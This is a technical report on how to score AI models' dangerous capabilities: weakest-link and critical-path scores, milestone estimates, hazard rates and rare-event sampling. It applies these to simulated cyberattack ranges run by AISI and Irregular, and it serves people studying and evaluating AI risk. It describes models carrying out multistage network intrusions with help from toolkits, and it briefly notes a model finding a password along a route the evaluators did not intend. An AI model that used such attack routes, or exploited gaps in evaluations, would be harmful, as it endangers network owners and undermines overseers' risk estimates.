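Pass marks have a similar problem. Suppose a model deserves a High rating and has a 90% chance of passing each of three tests. If the results are independent, the model passes all three only about 73% of the time.

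A single broken test can determine the whole score. If one of ten tests is impossible, an average loses at most ten points, but the weakest-link score is zero for every model. One of OpenAI's tests of AI research ability, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, had a similar flaw. It asked models to diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. The best score in OpenAI's March results was 8%, so a weakest-link score for research ability would probably have come from this test. OpenAI later dropped the test after finding that some of its problems could not be solved under test conditions.

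Refusals can have the same effect. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every question in one of OpenAI's biology tests, which would have given it a weakest-link score of zero regardless of its ability. OpenAI avoids this by counting refusals as successes when it compares models with its thresholds. On another biology test, that adjustment raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% mark.

Faults that inflate a result do less damage, because they change the minimum only if they affect the weakest skill.

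### When something else supplies the weak skill

An attacker can use a person instead of the model for some stages. If a person reliably completes the fifth stage of the invented chain, B's success rate on the whole chain rises from 4% to 81%, while A's rises only from 17% to 24%, which makes B far more dangerous than A.

The weakest-link score does not show this. A model that passed each stage only 5% of the time would have the same score as B, but with the same help it would still complete the chain less than once in 100,000 runs.

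Software can also supply the skill a model is weak in. In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested six language models on ten simulated networks, including a reconstruction of the data breach at the credit agency Equifax. On their own, none of the models carried out a full attack on any network, and only one copied out even a single file.

The models then used Incalmo, a toolkit that turns their ideas about how to attack into specific commands. With it, they fully compromised five of the ten networks and partly compromised four more. The models could apparently plan an attack well enough but couldn't turn the plan into working commands without it.

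The study shows that near-total failure can come from a gap that software can fill. It doesn't show that this toolkit would work on a real company's network, because the simulated networks had no active defences, the attacks relied on known vulnerabilities, and the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind. A toolkit may be a bigger problem for weakest-link scoring than a human helper, because once somebody has written it, other attackers can copy it.

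Sometimes a few facts are enough for a model to complete a task it would otherwise fail. One of OpenAI's simulated networks required an agent to find a modified program, figure out how it worked and exploit it. Models before GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses that the exploit needed.

An evaluator can allow for such help by leaving out any skill the attacker could get elsewhere and taking the minimum of the rest. With a person handling stage five, A still scores 70% and B scores 95%, so B correctly ranks above A. If the evaluator doesn't know what help an attacker might have, it helps to report the second-lowest score as well. A large gap between the two lowest scores, like B's 5% and 95%, means that one tool or one skilled person could supply everything that is missing.

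A weakest-link score is a reasonable ceiling on what a model can do alone, or against more targets than people could supervise. If every attack needs a person at one stage, the attacker can hit only as many targets as the staff can handle. That limit matters for OpenAI's High rating, which concerns bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. Inconsistency is especially hard for people to make up for, because they would have to check the agent's work at every step. But a low score is little evidence that a single attack on a valuable target would fail, because a capable group can assign its own expert to the stage the model can't do.

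## Critical-path scoring

The weakest-link score gives only an upper limit on how often an agent can complete a chain. Critical-path scoring estimates the completion rate by multiplying the success rates of the stages. For the invented models, this gives 16.8% for A (70% at every stage) and 4.1% for B (95% at four stages, 5% at one).

That calculation assumed independent stages, but the general rule doesn't need to. If an agent must pass n stages in order, then

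whole-chain success = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1 passed) × … × P(stage n | all earlier stages passed)

The bar means "given that". The formula holds however strongly the stages depend on one another, as long as each rate is conditional on passing the earlier stages. The second rate has to describe the agent just after it passes stage one, with the files, passwords and mistaken beliefs it has picked up. An evaluator who tests stage two from a clean start measures a different rate, so the product can be too high or too low.

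The product of an agent's stage pass rates can be too high because the agent's own work is often messier than a clean start. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes directly measuring the gap between this product and the actual success rate. If an agent passes one stage 90% of the time and another 80% of the time from clean states, the predicted success rate for both is 72%. If it completes both in only 30% of continuous runs, the gap is 42 points. The gap can be even larger in practice. One agent working on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, scored 93.2% when it did its tasks separately but 21.1% when it did them continuously.

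The product can also be too low. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a case where one hidden cause determines whether every stage succeeds. Suppose an attack has two stages, and both always work against targets running an old version of some software and never work against others. If 5% of targets run the old version, each stage succeeds in 5% of tests on fresh targets, and the product is 0.25%. But the full attack succeeds against 5% of targets, twenty times the product, because any target that falls to the first stage also falls to the second.

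### Alternative routes and fault trees

Many goals can be reached in more than one way. An intruder, for example, might get into a network with a stolen password or through an unpatched server. A map of such an operation is a graph with branches, and a single product covers only one path through it.

Engineers handle this with fault trees, which they developed to work out how a machine could fail. The event they fear goes at the top, and below it they draw the combinations of smaller events that would cause it. For an evaluator, the top event is the attacker's success. The tree has two basic kinds of junction. If the attacker needs all of several things, and these are independent, the evaluator multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them is enough, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of failure and subtracts the result from one:

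any of = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Suppose an agent tries to get in with a stolen password, which works 20% of the time, and through the server, which works 30% of the time. If the attempts are independent, it gets in 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44% of the time. If it then copies the data half the time, it succeeds in 22% of attacks. An evaluator who knew only about the server would estimate 15%.

The chance of success also depends on where the routes rejoin. Suppose there are twenty ways in, each with a 50% chance of working, and all of them lead to one locked database that the agent can open in 10% of attacks. The agent will almost certainly reach the database, so about 10% of attacks succeed. Treating these as twenty separate routes with a 5% chance each would give 64%, because it would count the same lock as twenty independent chances to get through.

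A fault tree includes only the routes that somebody thought of. OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.3-Codex to find a password in messages on their way to a logging service, so no tree drawn beforehand would have had a branch for it. If the other numbers are right, missing branches always make the estimate too low.

### Whether errors compound at a constant rate

An evaluator who hasn't tested every stage might try to predict success from the length of the chain alone. The simplest prediction assumes that each step succeeds with the same probability p, so all N steps succeed with probability p^N. At 99% per step, an agent would complete a 69-step chain slightly less than half the time.

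The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's time-horizon data. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning a fixed chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success then decays like a radioactive substance:

success at length t = (1/2)^(t/h)

The half-life h is the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work only a quarter of the time. Ord saw the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

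The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for the agent to do it more reliably. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 59-minute 50% horizon, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so the constant-rate assumption seems to overstate agents' reliability on short tasks.

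In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the hazard changes. A k of 1 means a constant hazard, a lower k means one that falls as the task goes on, and a higher k means one that rises. Every model's k came out below 1, typically around 0.6. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the two curves differ like this:

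| | Constant hazard | Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on an eight-hour task | 0.4% | 9% |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

A falling hazard would worry anyone relying on long chains to stop an agent, because an agent that survived the early stages would become less likely to fail as it went on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the time-horizon curve can't establish that the hazard falls. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and averaging over them can make a constant hazard look like a falling one.

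Suppose an agent's hazard is constant on every task, with a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. It succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same hazard, it would succeed on only 20% of the two-hour tasks (45% squared). The overall hazard seems to fall because the hard tasks contribute almost no successes at two hours.

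Repeated runs can help distinguish between these explanations. In the example, the chance that two runs at the same one-hour task both succeed is 36%, the same as for one run at a two-hour task. Under Zhao's assumptions, a constant hazard always produces this match. In METR's newer data, the median frontier model succeeded in both of two runs at a one-hour task about as often as it did in one run at a task of only 1.4 hours, which suggests that the hazard rises within a task.

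The result is still very uncertain. Nine of ten frontier models showed a rising hazard with reasonable statistical confidence, but none did when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people rather than estimating their times. Zhao also points out that the same pattern would appear if difficulty for an AI grows faster than human working time. METR's tasks can't be used to distinguish these explanations because nobody ran the same task at several lengths.

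More direct evidence comes from how agents perform after a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) collects several such results. An early coding agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one had failed. Some of that drop must come from edits that were hard on every try. A cleaner experiment gave models the knowledge and plan they needed, then put wrong answers into the record of their earlier work. Their later accuracy fell, so the earlier errors themselves made later ones more likely.

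Agents can also recover from errors, which p^N does not account for. Wang and colleagues use a model in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step after that has a 5% chance of making the failure permanent. Without recovery, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without permanent failure. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of fixing an existing error, about 60% do. These rates are invented, but they show that two agents that make mistakes equally often can have very different chances of getting through a long chain.

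Recovery rates look poor in practice. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents never recovered in 69.5% of the runs it examined and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Because they sampled only failed runs, their figures exclude any in which agents recovered fully and succeeded.

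Errors are not independent, and no reliable formula describes how they depend on one another, so an evaluator has to measure the conditional error rates.

### The milestone method

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind based a test procedure on the product of conditional rates to estimate success rates on tasks that models almost never completed, such as those involved in self-proliferation.

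The evaluator first runs the agent on the whole task several times. If no run succeeds, the evaluator divides the task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. For each milestone, the evaluator uses a solution written by a person to complete everything before it, then runs the agent several times from that point. The evaluator then multiplies the success rates for all the milestones.

The advantage of the milestone method is that it tests every stage. Suppose an agent passes each of a task's two milestones 5% of the time, so its true success rate on the whole task is 0.25%. In 100 runs of the whole task, the agent attempts the second milestone only about five times, and there is a 78% chance that it never completes the task. If the evaluator instead runs each half 100 times, which costs about the same, there is only about a 1% chance that at least one half has no successes.

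Variance measures how much an estimate would jump around if the evaluator repeated the whole exercise. For N runs of a whole task with success rate p, it is

p(1 − p) / N = 0.0025 × 0.9975 / 100 ≈ 0.0000249

For the product of two independently estimated rates, a and b, it is

(a² + a(1 − a)/N) × (b² + b(1 − b)/N) − a²b² ≈ 0.0000026

The whole-task estimate has about 9.6 times the variance of the milestone estimate. Its typical error is 0.50 percentage points, twice the rate being measured, compared with 0.16 points for the milestone estimate. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) show in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that splitting a task into milestones never increases the variance if each milestone gets as many runs as the whole task would have had.

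The gain disappears if the agent fails every run at some milestone. Multiplying the milestone success rates then gives zero, which is too confident an estimate after a handful of runs. Phuong and colleagues avoided this by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before testing. After ten failures in ten runs, the average estimate of a milestone's success rate is 1 in 12.

Two Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones in the task "Implement paper". Multiplying an estimated 1/12 chance of success at each milestone gives about a 1 in 21,000 chance of completing the task, and Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound of just under 1 in 2,700. These numbers depend heavily on how the evaluator divides the task. If the models had failed ten runs at each of eight milestones instead, the estimate would have been 1 in 430 million, about 20,000 times lower,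 without evidence that the models were that much less capable.

### Counting an expert's help in bits

When an agent couldn't pass a milestone, Phuong and colleagues had an expert steer it. At each step, the model proposes several possible actions, and the evaluator ranks them by how probable the model considers them. The expert takes the first one that looks likely to make progress. If that action is number i on the list, the help costs

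log₂(i × (i + 1)) bits

A bit is a unit of information, and here each bit halves the chance that the agent would have made the choice alone. The first action is scored at 1 bit and the third at 3.6. The evaluator adds up the bits for the whole task and calculates the success rate as 2^(−bits).

The expert method wrongly counts 1 bit even for a step on which the agent needs no help. Højmark and colleagues tested it on a task where an agent submits the number 1 and keeps doubling it. The agent succeeded in 96% of runs, but the method estimated its success rate at 0.4%, which is what eight steps at 1 bit each would give.

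Changing the conversion formula wouldn't solve this. Suppose an agent solves an easy task 90% of the time with 3 bits of help and a hard task 1% of the time with 13 bits. Adding ten trivial steps to the easy task, such as printing "hello world", raises its total to 13 bits. The agent still solves it about 90% of the time, so no formula based on bits alone can give the right success rate for both tasks.

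The method's underlying mistake is how it corrects for the expert's help. When the expert chooses good actions, the agent succeeds more often, so the evaluator has to scale the result down. The right correction compares how likely the agent was to take the chosen path alone with how likely it was to take it with the expert's help. If nearly every proposed action would have worked, the correction should be close to 1, but the bit formula never allows more than 1/2.

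The same researchers also had the expert count what share of the proposed actions would make progress, then multiplied those shares to estimate the agent's success rate. This worked well on the doubling task, giving 98%. On a task about quantities of freon gas, it gave 24%, but the agent reached the right answer 91% of the time.

Expert steering is still useful for finding out whether a model can produce a dangerous sequence of actions at all, and it works on tasks that have no natural milestones. But it doesn't show how often the model would produce that sequence without help.

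### Checking the estimates against real success rates

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks that agents could sometimes complete, so they could compare each estimate with a measured success rate. The tasks involved running code, using a command line and solving puzzles, and each had between two and eight milestones. The agents used GPT-4o for most tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo for some of the easier ones. The researchers ran each whole task and each milestone 100 times. Each milestone run normally started from one of the agent's own successful attempts at the previous milestone, rather than from a human solution.

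They graded the whole-task runs in two ways. Under ordered grading, an agent had to submit the right answer at every milestone, in order. Under final-answer grading, only the last answer counted. Here are six of the tasks:

| Task | Ordered grading | Milestone estimate | Final answer only | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a script twice | 1% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 46% | 39% | 79% | 0.4% |
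| Calculate freon volumes | 58% | 56% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Analyse food sales | 73% | 77% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Use a Fibonacci number | 27% | 25% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0.4% |

The milestone estimates fit the ordered results well. Only one of the ten measured rates lay outside the method's 97.5% interval. When only the final answer counted, seven did, and the method had underestimated the agent in all seven.

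Two of those seven misses were by less than two percentage points, which could easily be chance with 100 runs. Others were much too large for chance to explain. On the folder puzzles, for example, the top of the interval was 48%, but agents found the final answer in 79% of runs.

The method underestimated success because it counted only runs that followed the listed milestones. An agent could still finish the task after skipping an intermediate answer, doing things in a different order or making a mistake that didn't affect the end result. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method. They expect the problem to be worse in work such as debugging a large program, where there may be no natural order for fixing the bugs.

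The one miss under ordered grading had a different cause. On the script task, the agent passed the first milestone in only seven of 100 runs, all with poor solutions, and every run at the second milestone started from one of those seven. Using a human-written starting point instead raised the estimate from 0.1% to 4.3%, well above the measured rate of 1%.

Seven starting points are a small sample, however many runs the evaluator makes from them. The interval is too narrow because it treats the 100 second-stage runs as independent. The measured rate is also uncertain because it is based on a single success. If the true rate were 0.3%, the top of the interval, 100 runs would still produce at least one success about a quarter of the time.

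A bigger limitation is that nine of the ten tasks had success rates of at least 20%, even under ordered grading. The milestone method is meant for tasks where success is too rare to measure directly, which also makes the method hardest to check on those tasks.

### Estimating rare successes since 2024

Højmark and colleagues suggested borrowing techniques from fields that have long estimated rare events, such as reliability engineering. Researchers have since adapted two of the main ones to language models.

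The first, multilevel splitting, closely resembles the version of the milestone method that Højmark and colleagues tested. The evaluator starts many runs, copies those that get furthest, and continues from the copies. Repeating this moves the runs towards the rare event, and multiplying together the shares that survive each round estimates the event's probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies splitting to a model's internal activity rather than to milestones in a task. The method less often gives an estimate of zero for an event that can happen.

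Splitting a long agent task requires saving runs partway through and restarting them, which is difficult. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training software agents, can resume from any recorded intermediate state. It saves the computer environment and the agent's context together, and only between turns, because saving the environment halfway through a series of tool calls would leave the context out of step with what had happened. *SPROUT* doesn't estimate probabilities, but an evaluator could use the same method of saving and restarting runs to do so.

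The second technique, importance sampling, changes the model so that the rare event becomes common, then corrects for the change. Suppose an altered model produces a harmful answer 10% of the time, and the original model is a million times less likely to produce each of those answers. The original's rate is then one in ten million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that estimates of the rate of harmful answers from 1,000 samples mostly agree with brute-force estimates from 10,000.

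Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went much further, to events as rare as one in a billion. They trained small changes into a model's weights to make the event more likely while keeping the corrections stable. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) explores outputs by making small changes to them. When Yang, Mittal and colleagues tested a similar method, it produced no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

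Even the successful estimates were rough. For events rarer than one in ten million, the 95th-percentile error on GPT-2 averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. Estimates this rough are still useful for telling a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-billion risk.

Yang and colleagues used models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, because checking the estimates took so much sampling. Long outputs are another obstacle, because the correction for a whole output is the product of the corrections for every token, so small differences compound. If the altered model is 1% more likely to choose each of 1,000 tokens, the total correction is a factor of about 21,000. AISI's hacking runs could use up to 2.5 million tokens.

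These studies estimate how often a model writes a particular kind of text, but none estimates how often an agent completes a long operation with tools, which would also require the evaluator to decide what counts as progress toward completion. For dangerous chains of steps, the milestone method and its variants are still the practical choice, despite their known bias.

### When the product is sound and when it understates danger

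The product of the stage success rates is a sound estimate of the chance that a single attempt succeeds if three conditions hold. Every workable route must pass through the milestones in order. The evaluator must start each stage from many different states that the agent reached by itself. The agent must also succeed at each stage often enough for the evaluator to measure the rate.

Some tasks come close to meeting the first condition. Højmark and colleagues thought a DeepMind task involving a Bitcoin wallet was a good fit because they could hardly imagine another way of doing it. At the other extreme, Phuong and colleagues struggled to define milestones for a task about a computer worm because the right next step depended heavily on how the model inside the worm behaved.

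If other routes exist, the product underestimates the agent's chance of completing the whole operation, so a safety case that relies on it would understate the risk. Human-written starting points can raise the product because the agent doesn't have to work with its own earlier mistakes. They can also lower it, because the agent may not understand the files and notes it is given.

Even a correct success rate for one attempt can understate the chance that an attack succeeds if the attacker can try again. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed the "Implement paper" result, ten failures at each of four milestones. They calculated how many attempts an agent could make with the result still showing, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing the chain was at most 1%. They counted each try at a single milestone as one attempt. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent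 back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.

With four milestones and rare successes, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the risk if each failure erases all progress, but can multiply it by almost 16 if progress is saved. Both results assume that the agent has no route around the milestones and that no stage is easier for it in the real operation than in the test. Observing the agent fail at the milestones doesn't test either assumption.

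A modest number of whole-task runs can reveal a serious underestimate. If the milestones imply a success rate of 0.25%, 100 full runs should produce two or more successes less than 3% of the time. Two successes would be a good reason to distrust the product of the milestone probabilities and look for a route that the milestones left out. Zero successes would be much less informative, because that is the most likely result at 0.25% and would still happen 37% of the time if the true rate were 1%.

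## Evidence from simulated cyberattacks

Tests of hacking provide the best published evidence on how scores for separate skills relate to success at a whole operation. Evaluators have given the same models both short challenges and longer attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must work through from one machine to the next. The comparisons are imperfect because the short challenges are rarely stages of the longer attacks, and evaluators usually run each model only about ten times on a range.

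### Expert puzzles and a 32-step attack

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports the Anthropic model's results on both this range and AISI's capture-the-flag puzzles.

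Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its runs at expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

The model's 73% success rate on expert puzzles was far too high as a forecast for the whole attack, which it completed 30% of the time. Treating each of the 32 steps as an expert puzzle gives a forecast of 0.73³², or about 1 in 24,000, which is far too low. A 30% success rate is roughly what the model would get on four expert puzzles in a row (0.73⁴ = 28%), so most of the steps must be much easier than an expert puzzle. The number of hard steps can't be worked out from the puzzle score.

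Puzzle scores gave some idea of which models could finish The Last Ones. gentic news' *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds* lists expert-puzzle scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Only the first two had finished The Last Ones at that point. Four models are too few to establish a threshold, but one would expect this pattern if general hacking ability mattered for both tests.

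### Steps completed and runs finished

AISI also counts how many of the 32 steps each run completes. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never completed all 32. With partial credit for each step, the two models would score 69% and 50%.

To see how often such agents ought to finish, suppose that every step has the same success rate p and that a run ends at its first failure. Then

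average steps completed = p + p² + p³ + … + p³²

and the agent finishes the attack with probability p³². Solving the equation for each model's average gives these predictions:

| Model | Average steps | Implied success rate per step | Predicted to finish | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Both models finished less often than predicted, but chance could explain the difference. An agent with a 22% chance of finishing each run would fail all ten runs about 8% of the time, and one with a 46% chance would finish three or fewer of ten runs about a quarter of the time.

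Mythos Preview's ten runs averaged 22 steps, for a total of 220. The three finished runs account for 96 of those, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, barely further than Opus 4.6 usually got. If all steps were equally hard, the failed runs would have ended after 13 or 14 steps on average. This suggests that a hard stretch somewhere past the middle stopped most runs of both models, with fewer serious obstacles after it. Seven runs can't prove this, but a count of how many runs ended at each step would come close to proving it.

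An average of 16 steps could arise in two ways, and the difference matters when judging Opus 4.6. If each run had a 22% chance of finishing, an attacker who ran the model ten times would have a 92% chance of at least one success. If every run stopped at the same obstacle after step 16, more runs would achieve nothing, but one hint or a better tool might be enough to get the model through.

### What ten runs can show

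Three successes in ten runs give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be just as rare.

| Result on AISI's ranges | Finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
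| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The table includes results that AISI published in May, after it received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in the model's development). Out of twenty runs in total, the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones six times and the earlier one three times. If the two were equally good, the newer one would still get six or more of the nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. Likewise, if Opus 4.6 and the earlier Mythos Preview were equally good, all three successes would go to Mythos Preview 11% of the time.

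Finished runs alone are therefore weak evidence that one of these models is better than another. The number of steps completed is more informative, so partial credit works well for ranking models on this range, but less well for estimating how often they finish.

These intervals are also valid only if each run starts afresh. In tests at RAND, Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using the progress a different model had already made against a target. An evaluator who forgets to reset a network between runs could count several successes that all depend on one break-in.

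### A shorter chain that was harder to finish

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The earlier Mythos Preview could finish a 32-step attack but not this one, so the number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's difficulty.

The model got stuck in the sections that involved ordinary IT, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Interpreting a weakest-link score as a measure of that skill, because it was the range's distinctive one, would have misidentified the weakness. The milestone method could have tested the two skills separately by starting some runs with the IT sections already done.

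The newer checkpoint then finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs. This is consistent with the earlier version having been fairly close to success but blocked by something unrelated to industrial systems. The newer version may also have improved at the industrial part, and the finished runs don't show which explanation is right.

The two versions of Mythos Preview caused confusion because they shared a name. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that AISI had first tested an early internal checkpoint, while Anthropic gave the stronger version to organisations that were using it to secure their software. Some people used the weaker version's results to argue that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. A safety claim has to specify which version the evaluator tested, since a month-old result may describe a model that nobody is using.

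The Cooling Tower results also show that a composite index can omit a result because of how it was reported. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, which placed the stronger Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend. For AISI's ranges, the index uses the average number of steps completed. AISI had published only the number of finished runs for Cooling Tower, so Epoch AI had to leave out the first time any model finished that range.

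### Cyber time horizons

AISI calculates time horizons from its suite of narrow hacking tasks rather than its ranges. For just over a third of the tasks, the length is the time experts actually took, and for the rest it is an expert estimate. AISI sets the horizon at an 80% success rate and limits every run to 2.5 million tokens so that old and new models get the same budget. Under those conditions, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

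By May 2026, the newest models were too capable for the suite to measure well. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six in every run. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and it always solved the sixth when AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate time horizons.

Mythos Preview had a perfect record on tasks of 8 to 12 hours, but even the newer checkpoint failed four of ten runs on The Last Ones, a 20-hour simulated attack, with 40 times as many tokens available. Its reliability may fall sharply between 12 and 20 hours, or moving through a network may be harder for an AI than solving a self-contained puzzle of the same length. AISI's tasks are too short to distinguish these explanations. AISI calls time horizons inexact predictors because some tasks that humans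 finish quickly are hard for AI, and some that take humans a long time are easy for it.

The time horizons are more reliable as a measure of how fast models are improving, which can be estimated even if the tasks don't resemble an actual attack. Before the newest models arrived, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model changes that estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period.

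### How token budgets change the comparison

A model's success rate can depend heavily on how long the evaluator lets it work. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular ran hacking tasks with much larger limits than usual, 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Older models tended to get stuck early, so raising the limit mostly added cost. Models released since November 2025 made good use of limits 10 to 50 times the usual size. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, they succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

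The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points for each of the 4.6 doublings. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens might conclude that the model was incapable.

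With the larger budget of 50 million tokens, a single run cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60, but evaluating many tasks several times each is expensive. AISI suggests calculating the expected cost per success at several token limits. This cost is high at very low limits because hardly any runs succeed. It falls as more runs succeed, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest of these costs is a sensible estimate of what an attacker would pay.

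The samples were too small to give precise success rates, and METR's results suggest that some kinds of software work don't benefit from larger token budgets in the same way. Still, differences in budget complicate every comparison between AISI's puzzles and its ranges. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for easier puzzles, 50 million for harder ones and 100 million for the range called The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still making progress on that range when it reached the limit, so its 30% completion rate partly reflects the budget AISI set.

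### GPT-5.2-Codex and Irregular's scenarios

OpenAI's December 2025 safety report for GPT-5.2-Codex shows the clearest published gap between performance on separate attack skills and on longer operations. Irregular gave the model medium and hard challenges in three categories, with up to 1,000 turns for each. According to OpenAI, the model succeeded in 79% of runs at simulated network attacks, 80% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 49% at evading detection. It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of longer operations.

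Irregular builds the CyScenarioBench scenarios from real incidents. Its researchers work out what decisions the attackers made and what constraints they faced, then draw attack trees, which map the possible routes and what each step requires. They then build an environment that no model has seen. A scenario may include simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive, meeting recordings that contain login details, and security tools that react to what the agent does. Agents fail when they lose track of the state of the network, choose the wrong branch, pursue a dead end or fail to repair their own mistakes.

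Simple compounding explains much of the gap between the model's 69% average on individual challenges and its zero on full scenarios. If a scenario required one challenge of each of the three kinds, and success on each were independent, the model would succeed 31% of the time. With two of each kind, it would succeed about 10% of the time, and with three of each, 3%. Irregular's account of how agents fail makes it plausible that the model also had trouble combining its skills, but the zero alone doesn't show how much of the gap came from that and how much from the number of steps.

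Later OpenAI models were given the same kinds of test. The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from Irregular. The product column shows the three category scores multiplied together, as if each scenario needed one challenge of each kind.

| Model | Network attacks | Vulnerabilities | Evasion | Average | Product | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | 69% | 31% | 0% |
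| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 85% | 51% | 77% | 41% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 84% | 52% | 59% |

The score on the weakest skill, evasion, rose only from 49% to 52%, while the success rate on whole scenarios rose from 0% to 59%. A measure based on the weakest skill would have missed almost all of this progress. GPT-6 Astra also completed scenarios more often than it passed the evasion challenges. This would be impossible if every scenario included a stage as hard as those challenges, so the scenarios must often require less evasion or an easier kind. The lowest skill score sets an upper limit on success at a whole attack only if the attack requires that skill at the same level of difficulty.

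The average and the product both rank the three models correctly. Neither would have estimated GPT-5.2-Codex's score well, and the product was too low for GPT-6 Astra. Small improvements in per-step success rates near 100% may explain why whole-scenario success rose so fast. Raising an agent's success rate on each network step from 94% to 100% raises its chance of getting through ten of them from 54% to 100%.

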